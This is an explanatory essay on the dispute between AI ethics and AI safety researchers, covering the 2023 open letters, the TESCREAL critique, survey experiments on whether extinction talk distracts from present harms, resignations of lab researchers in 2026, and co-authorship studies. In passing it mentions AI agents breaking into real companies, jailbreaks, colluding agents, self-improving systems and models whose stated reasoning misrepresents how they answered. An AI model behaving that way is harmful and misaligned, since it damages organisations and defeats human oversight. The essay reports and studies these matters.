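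The four authors complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to software. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate.

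"None" was too strong. The letter did mention propaganda, job loss and the power of "unelected tech leaders", and it called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But it did not mention discrimination or the workers who filter disturbing material out of models' outputs. Mitchell's complaint about priorities is more accurate. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her as saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

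Two months later the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was "crucial" to address the harms people were already suffering. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks. Discrimination, for example by hiring tools, was again missing from the list.

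That July, Bender objected to journalists calling the dispute a schism because, she said, the two sides had never been one community. She saw two separate lines of work, only one of which counted as scholarship, and thought journalists had paired them partly because both were competing for policymakers' attention. She was right about the history, since the two fields grew from different traditions. Her judgement about scholarship is harder to accept now that biosecurity researchers have run a randomized trial with novices in a real laboratory.

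### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the criticism further by asking why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They attributed this goal to a group of overlapping beliefs that they named TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward, in different ways, to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Rationalism here means a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

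DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the argument of Gebru and Torres, who trace the values behind much AGI work to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and say that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Silva adds that fear of an apocalypse has made people in these circles want to develop AGI first, rather than stopping them from developing it.

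The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. They share some premises, such as that AI will transform the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without wanting to settle space or redesign the human body.

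Brennan also argued that the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has good reason to worry even if they give no weight to people who may live a million years from now. This is a strong reply to the charge that concern about extinction depends on longtermism. As Brennan points out, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so a person can reject the whole bundle and still want what the pause letter called for, or more.

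Brennan's reply does less to answer the charge about accountability. A company can use the word "safety" to deflect questions about its hiring product even if its staff hold seven different philosophies. Finding out whether companies do this requires evidence about their conduct, which a history of ideas can't provide.

### Turning the argument into testable claims

The distraction argument combines several claims that need different evidence. Evidence about newspaper readers, for example, is of little use for judging a claim about budgets. The table lists each claim with a result that would support or weaken it.

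| | Claim | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public concern** | People who read about extinction care less about present harms | Their ratings of present harms fall | Their ratings stay level or rise |
| **Media coverage** | Extinction stories replace stories about present harms | Coverage of present harms falls as extinction coverage grows | Both grow together |
| **Funding** | Money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to ethics | A donor or ministry moves money from one to the other | The money comes from donors who would not have funded ethics |
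| **Legislative time** | Frontier bills crowd out bills on discrimination | Legislators drop a discrimination bill to make room | The same legislature passes both |
| **Corporate influence** | Companies use talk of catastrophe to escape rules on present harms | They cite catastrophe when they oppose such rules | They rely on other arguments, or fight both kinds of rule |

Each claim is also causal, and causation is difficult to show. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about extinction. A chart showing that extinction talk and investment both rose in 2023 would fit either explanation.

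### The survey experiments on public concern

Researchers have tested only one of these claims, the one about public concern, in a large experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online surveys with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

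The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

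The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted p-value estimates how easily chance could produce a difference that large, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. This adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would make about three of them look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

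| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can cause existential harm (1–5)** | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| **AI can cause immediate harm (1–5)** | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| **Impact of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

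The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, though the effect was less clear when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale. Only one of the lower rows, which cover immediate harms, has a negative number, meaning less concern. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The larger third study did not find this drop. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a small fall remains possible but one of 0.4 looks unlikely.

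Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is strange if they took human extinction literally, and it suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't measure very large harms well.

Another limit is that participants read five headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader may see such stories for years. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples only by ideology and sex. All three studies also took place before AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026. The most important limit for the distraction argument is that participants rated risks one at a time, so they could give bias and extinction nine out of ten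 each, whereas a minister with one vacant post has to choose which risk to assign it to.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the result by citing it as showing that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) seems about right in concluding that the experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals but leave open whether concern about catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

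Experts do not seem fixated on extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts picked, from a list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose the top risk, weapons and cyber-attacks, while 23.5 per cent chose concentration of power and 22.1 per cent chose disinformation. A single survey can't show what these experts would have chosen without the 2023 letters, though some of the concern predates the letters. In a 2022 survey cited in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 36 per cent of 327 computational linguistics researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

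### Money and media coverage

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year comparison of what donors and governments spend on each field, so the claim that concern about catastrophe diverts funding relies on individual cases. The Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. That gift diverted money from present harms only if Musk would otherwise have paid for fairness audits, which seems unlikely.

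Brennan says Coefficient Giving splits its money between charities that mainly help people alive now and charities that mainly help future generations. If it lost interest in AI, its AI money would more likely go to pandemic prevention or malaria nets than to FAccT authors. Funding for public-interest work has also grown since the letters, notably through the Humanity AI pledge of October 2025.

Public funding supports the distraction argument better, since the British government ended its small fairness grants while promising the AI Security Institute much more. But ministers justified the institute's narrower remit by national security, not human extinction. Concern about weapons and cyber-attacks had displaced concern about bias, whereas DAIR had complained about attention to imaginary minds.

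The data on media coverage are also weak. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the claim that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes, but this does not show what the newspapers would have printed instead. Signatures are a crude measure of interest. The pause letter had more than 2,000 within days and about 31,800 by 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had about 134,000. Some early signatures on the pause letter were fakes, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute then began to verify new ones.

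Attention also does not always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The authors work for campaigning organisations and a think-tank, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, extinction stories may take up space in the news without winning much support for frontier AI governance.

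### Legislation and corporate influence

The legislative record is mostly evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with their own letter. They were sceptical about its more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. The Act that followed covers both catastrophic risks and present harms, as do the laws of California and Illinois. Colorado passed its original law on algorithmic discrimination a year after the extinction statement.

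The evidence of displacement is stronger where officials had to agree on a short list or had few specialists. The first happened with the EU code, where discrimination dropped out of the required risks, and the second at the British institute. Evaluators who spend a month on cyber-attacks can't also spend it on job applications, whereas a parliament can pass two laws in a session. Further tests of the distraction argument would probably do better to start with staff time and test lists than with counts of bills.

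*Measuring the Machine* reports that some critics of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and that the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Musk, who signed the pause letter, had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so he may have been glad to see it stop. But the accusation does not fit everyone who signed. The pause letter asked for an immediate halt at every leading lab, including OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4.

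*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but doubts that talk of extinction gives them this power. It notes that companies' public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, since those damage their brands. It also argues that certain OpenAI agreements restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which one would not expect from a company using extinction to distract from other harms.

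Companies can also resist rules by promising an attractive future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how AGI developers present their work as a moral duty, either to avert a catastrophe or to transform civilisation. Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent so many deaths that slowing it down would be "a form of murder". A legislator who believed him would have no reason to regulate either the hiring tool or the cyber-capable model.

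Musk's case comes closest to supporting the accusation. He signed the pause letter, which warned about future AI, and three years later his company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on present harm. But xAI's constitutional challenge did not need to mention catastrophe, and the lawsuit does not show that Musk's warning helped the opposition to the law.

### The complaint from the other side

People in AI safety, in turn, complain that AI ethics overlooks the largest stakes. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* answers with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An editor who wants to drop the subject therefore has to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, not just call it speculative.

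This works as a reply to *Nature*'s headline, but it is weaker as a guide to priorities because it establishes when a risk deserves some attention, not how much. Ethics researchers can accept the principle and still ask why people harmed by present systems should wait. DAIR's reply listed some of them, including gig workers, immigrants subject to automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs. It also said that they should have a say in what happens, and a probability estimate cannot settle who should be consulted.

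The other complaint, made by some engineers, is that ethics research is hard to turn into requirements. A team can test a rule like "Never give instructions for making a nerve agent", but not "Do not perpetuate injustice". Even "treat both groups equally" has several incompatible meanings, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

But once somebody has chosen a fairness metric, the requirement is as exact as any in cybersecurity. New York City's law specifies which ratio auditors must calculate, and a legislature could add a minimum in one sentence. A ban can be even simpler, since an employer that must not use AI to infer its workers' emotions knows how to comply without measuring anything. Engineers sometimes seem to want the moral choice made for them before they start, but they face the same choice when they decide whose instructions a model should follow.

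Gebru and Torres argue that AGI is itself a poor engineering goal, because nobody can specify or thoroughly test a system meant to do everything in every setting. They want developers to build systems with defined tasks instead. The hiring tool meets that standard, though they might still object to its scores. Their advice would remove many frontier risks if everyone followed it, but companies have already built general-purpose models, which still need to be tested.

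### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

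Coxon's claim of sincerity has some support, because he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and still worked there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That figure is Hubinger's personal judgement, so it is much stronger evidence of what he believes than of the risk.

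Coxon's claims were more moderate than the headlines. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and could at worst perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared later systems that improved faster than people could supervise them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

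Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger of AI but felt they had to build it first, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He and Silva would disagree about whether the danger is real, but both describe fear of AI as a motive for building it.

Free Press Journal reports that Bilal Chughtai then resigned from Google DeepMind's safety research, warning that humanity might be running out of time. It also reports that his former colleague Josh Engels had left for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to pace their development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would welcome federal safety requirements, while Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported independent oversight and a slower pace. In 2023, none of the leading labs had agreed to a pause.

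The reaction was also stronger than in 2023. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said effective altruism had caused an unfounded panic and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Like Gebru and Torres, Sankar attributed the alarm to an ideology, but he was defending the industry, while they wanted to hold it to account.

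### Do extinction warnings get too much coverage?

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for arguing that AI is "normal technology", which Quartz explains as important but ultimately ordinary. In an essay written soon after Coxon's resignation, they suggested that the warnings were sincere but mistaken, and were making AI safety harder to achieve.

They agreed with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and gave pandemics as the main example. A 2019 report had estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, but governments had not paid for it. They thought cybersecurity was in a worse state. They also took seriously the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, such as chatbots drawing readers away from news websites.

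Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the media give such dangers little coverage compared with extinction. When AI agents broke into real companies over the summer, the press printed what the two called a smattering of headlines. By their estimate, Coxon's resignation got orders of magnitude more attention.

The direction is plausible, since one of Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views. However, the essay did not count news stories, and views on X reflect what people shared with each other as well as what editors chose to print. The essay's own explanations for the poor coverage of the break-ins also weaken the claim. It notes that hacks are in the news every day and that this one, as far as anyone knew, had harmed no ordinary people. Both would have kept the story off front pages even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

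Coxon's story also had the advantages of a young insider who gave up his shares and a senior colleague who agreed with him in public. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that people had warned of extinction many times before without this effect, so the subject alone can't explain it. A fairer test would compare Coxon's resignation with one over a present harm. Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, is an obvious candidate, although AI received much less coverage then. Someone could count articles in the same newspapers for a month after each event and adjust for their overall coverage of AI.

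Safety researchers could also reply that extinction warnings draw attention to the better-grounded dangers. Coxon used the Hugging Face break-in as evidence in his interviews, and some of his audience may have first heard of it there. That would make the two subjects complements, as in the Zurich experiments. But a person who hears about the break-in only as a step towards human extinction may dismiss it along with the forecast, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor feared.

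Officials did not closely follow the headlines in deciding what to address. OpenAI answered questions at the Australian inquiry because of the break-ins. The president responded to the extinction warnings by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, but later that month he and six companies signed the voluntary accord on safety controls. It is hard to tell how much the warnings or the break-ins contributed to the accord.

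Narayanan and Kapoor also cited Gallup polls in which only about half a per cent of Americans named AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, though many say they are concerned when asked directly. Since so few people put AI first, stories about extinction and stories about hiring software probably compete more with other news than with each other.

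## How separate are the two communities, and should they work together?

To see how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, Roytburg and Miller examined 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve academic conferences. Nine of the conferences cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning.

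### How papers and authors got their labels

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Many of the matching papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and reject any paper whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers. A paper counted as purely safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, purely ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all of each author's papers. The network analysis covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

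| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| **Authors with at least two papers** | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Only about one paper in ten was mixed, compared with 51 per cent of authors. The figure for authors probably exaggerates how many people work in both fields, because one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed. For example, someone with nine papers on reward hacking and one that mentions hate speech counts as mixed.

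### What the 83 per cent figure means

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of the links in a network of co-authors join people of the same group. They consider this share, called homophily, the starkest evidence of a split.

To judge whether that is high, suppose the 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors had formed links at random. Safety authors are 55.1 per cent of these people and ethics authors 44.9 per cent, so the expected share of links joining like with like is:

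0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.51

About 49 per cent of links would then cross between the fields. Roytburg and Miller found about 17 per cent, roughly a third of that.

Their figures for the separate fields look odd at first. Homophily was 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, both lower than the overall figure. This can happen because a link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but also lowers each field's own figure. Out of every 100 links, the published percentages imply that 46.9 joined two safety authors, 36.2 joined two ethics authors and 16.9 joined one of each:

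- overall: (46.9 + 36.2) / 100 = 83.1%
- safety: 46.9 / (46.9 + 16.9) = 73.5%
- ethics: 36.2 / (36.2 + 16.9) = 68.2%

The numbers fit a count with only two groups and no separate one for mixed authors. The 83.1 per cent can't all be collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field, as Roytburg and Miller describe them. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, it would contain at least one keyword from either field's list, and that keyword would make one of them a mixed author. This labelling therefore rules out links between pure authors from opposite fields, so a count that left out mixed authors would have given 100 per cent.

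Roytburg and Miller must have assigned authors who work in both fields to one or the other, presumably by which field's keywords each author used more. This hardly changes the baseline, because with two groups, random links join people in the same group about half the time or more, however the people are divided. But many of the links counted as within one field may join two people who both work in both fields.

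Some of the homophily also comes from labelling authors by their papers. Two people who wrote both of their papers together automatically get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times, but shuffling removes this automatic similarity, so it cannot show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from it. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on the papers each wrote without the other. Roytburg and Miller have released their data, so someone could run this test.

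### Who connects the two fields

Even people who never write together may have co-authors in common. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, lay on 88.1 per cent of them. (Their abstract attributes the bridging to 5 per cent of papers, but the figures in their results concern authors.)

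Nearly all of this concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general, because a few prolific people write with many others. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the best-connected 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The concentration is therefore weak evidence that a few resignations could cut the fields off from each other.

Roytburg and Miller's figures do not support their further claim that connections between the fields break down much faster than in their random comparisons when they remove the best-connected authors. After they removed 200 people, the top 5 per cent of the remaining authors lay on 50.8 per cent of the chains, compared with 47.5 per cent after they shuffled the labels and 18.3 per cent after they rewired the links at random.

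Their test of distance is more convincing. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against 21.5 per cent with random labels. Surprisingly, the figure for ethics–ethics pairs was only 15.0 per cent, so an ethics researcher was slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. For safety–safety pairs, it was 23.6 per cent. By seven steps, the gap between same-field and cross-field pairs was too small to distinguish from chance.

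People in the two fields seem to write together less than one would expect, but how much less is uncertain. Co-authorship also misses some of the influence between the fields, because a safety researcher may read every FAccT paper and change her work as a result without ever co-authoring one.

### What they write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the contents of 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. They took 383 of the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the rest from 35 organisations and other individual researchers.

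Researchers drew up lists of 60 risks from AI ethics and 56 from AI safety, and one of them then gave each paper up to three labels. Some risks appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, such as software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and people's lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Others appeared almost entirely in safety papers, such as systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

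Seven kinds of risk were common to both fields:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- lack of transparency about data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

The two fields share headings but have different aims. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can hold a system's owner to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. If the hiring tool were used in a new city with different applicants, a safety researcher would check whether its accuracy fell, and an ethics researcher would check whether it fell further for one group. Their methods also differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor models' written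 reasoning for signs of trouble, which the ethics papers did not study.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. By this measure the two fields have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. One possible reason is that safety researchers have taken up social questions. Another, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about, is that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both fields now also study language models, so a paper about jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's refusals) and one about a chatbot's stereotypes would share a lot of vocabulary even if their authors had nothing else in common.

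A second person might also have labelled the papers differently, and titles and abstracts often leave out a paper's discussion of its social consequences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, partly because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice. But it is the most obvious place to look for overlap, so their results may understate how much the two communities overlap.

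The two studies are reasonably compatible, since people can work on similar problems without working together. That would make the separation more social than intellectual, which is also how Roytburg and Miller interpret their results.

### How much of this is about governance?

Both studies are far more informative about research than about rule-making, and they classify governance differently. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on their ethics list and told the language model that ethics includes governance, so a paper on licences for frontier developers would probably have counted as ethics, or as mixed if it also mentioned existential risk. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, the same paper would count as safety if they found it on GovAI's website and as ethics if it appeared at FAccT.

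So neither study can show how often frontier governance specialists work with people in AI ethics policy. Counting co-authors would also miss much of what these people do, such as advising the same minister or giving evidence to the same committee.

### Culture and careers

Conference papers show little about how people enter a field. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four ways its members develop and spread ideas: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

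They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on risks from AI. The student gets a job building language models and follows safety research on the community's forums, but never has to attend the FAccT conference or meet anyone who studies benefits software. A student who came to AI through discrimination law could just as easily never visit the forums.

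Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need to understand how this culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims. This matters most for forecasting, where direct evidence is scarce. If 50 forecasters who read the same forums agree on when AI will surpass humans, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who made their estimates independently. Understanding the culture matters less when researchers can test a claim by experiment, as in the biology trial with novices.

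Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism more gently. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. They can publish faster, since a blog post about a new model can appear the same week, but they probably get less scrutiny from hostile reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

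According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, nobody has done comparable work on the culture of AI ethics. Ethics researchers also have shared moral commitments, and a similar study might find blind spots among them. Without one, a reader of this literature could easily conclude that only safety researchers' work is shaped by a culture.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues object to the idea that there are two communities. They suggest ways for individuals to keep the disagreement from becoming "us" against "them". They say the same lessons apply to other disputes, such as the one between people who want to speed up AI development and people who want caution.

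That dispute had become more prominent in American politics by September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes several factions besides AI ethics, including accelerationists and their allies on the "tech right", who oppose most regulation; a populist right worried about jobs, child safety and corporate power; "safetyists", who call publicly for rules against catastrophe; effective altruists, who in this account mainly fund such work; and people who regard AI as normal technology.

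The guide helps explain coalitions that don't fit a two-sided picture. In September Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both called for significant restrictions on AI. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a ban on China's access to American AI technology.

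Some of the guide's distinctions are too neat. The line between safetyists and effective altruists is especially doubtful, because the guide counts Eliezer Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he is best known for campaigning against the development of superintelligence. The factions are also political groups, and a researcher can work in a field without joining the faction that journalists associate with it. For example, someone who tests models for cyber-offence might think AI is normal technology and still want the tests done well.

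The objection about the number of sides therefore weakens the popular picture more than it weakens the network study, because people who write papers can cluster into two groups even if the public argument has six sides.

### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension between the fields. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they refuse to discuss the disagreement, for instance by saying they only do technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", both sides attend the same meeting or sit on the same committee but pursue separate agendas. In "critical bridging", they state their disagreements openly and work together where possible.

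Coexistence is probably the easiest arrangement to mistake for cooperation. Roytburg and Miller note that even the call for papers of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tends to put the two sets of topics in separate tracks. The EU AI Act similarly separates them in law, and the drawback is that legislators could postpone the rules for hiring tools without touching the rules for frontier models.

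Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and prefer joint work on particular problems to attempts to unite the communities or reconcile their philosophies. This seems sensible, since researchers can replace a badly designed benchmark even if they never settle a philosophical dispute about future generations. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show only that the fields have problems in common. They did not test whether joint projects produce better results than separate ones.

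They also concede that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would let a company look responsible without changing anything. *Gender Shades* is a good example of confrontation being productive, at least with industry. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru named the companies whose programs failed, which is uncomfortable but hard to ignore.

### Separate fields, limited cooperation or a merger

Specialisation has advantages. An expert on nerve agents gains little from also learning employment law. Separate fields with separate funders are also harder to silence. When British ministers removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, academics at FAccT could keep studying it because they did not depend on the institute. The main disadvantage is that problems which belong to neither field, such as job loss, may get no attention from either.

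People who want to merge the two communities sometimes start from a definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, an audit of the hiring tool would be AI safety, and so would most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the account simple and appealing, but point out that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

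A broader definition would make it harder to say that discrimination is somebody else's subject. But it would not add any auditors, and a director who could spend money on either subject under the same heading might spend it all on one. The British institute, whose first remit covered both subjects, is an example of this risk. A merger could also harm frontier AI governance if staff who were testing for cyber-attacks were moved to deal with a public scandal over hiring software.

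In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that safety researchers should change what they study. They consider the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach places a system's technical risks within the larger social systems it belongs to. Lazar and Nelson also observe that big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products.

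The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them, because a purely technical account would cover the faulty training but leave out the warnings that the company missed. Lazar and Nelson's "only" is harder to defend. If a software flaw let a thief copy a model's weights, fixing it would reduce the danger even if nobody had analysed the company's incentives.

Seth Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that it brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) later listed research areas that the groups could share. Its co-authors include Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who helped to examine the Safety Conception, and Luke Thorburn, who helped to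 write *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a small example of how much this literature owes to a few people.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* presents its proposals as extensions of AI safety. An ethics researcher might reasonably reply that her field has studied systems together with their surroundings for years, and that safety researchers are giving her subject a new name. She may accept the new name if it brings her funding and a seat on the panel that decides what to test, but safety researchers will confirm her complaint if they repeat her work without citing it.

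### Cooperation without agreement on priorities

In *AI Governance* (2022), GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, thinks it is usually unhelpful to describe AI ethics and work on existential risk as in conflict, because the research and policy they need often overlap. He recommends "scalable governance", a less ambitious proposal than a merger, which means finding solutions to pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. He compares it to a change within safety research, where people who once relied on thought experiments about superintelligence increasingly test methods on existing systems.

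A duty to report incidents is a good candidate for a scalable measure. A regulator that learns to collect honest reports about unfair rejections will have forms, staff and legal experience that it can use when an AI agent breaks into a network. By contrast, a minimum impact ratio for hiring tools would protect applicants but do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who used scalability to decide what to fund would put such measures last, though Dafoe does not say that governments should neglect them. Ethics researchers could then fairly complain that present victims count only when helping them also prepares governments for other problems.

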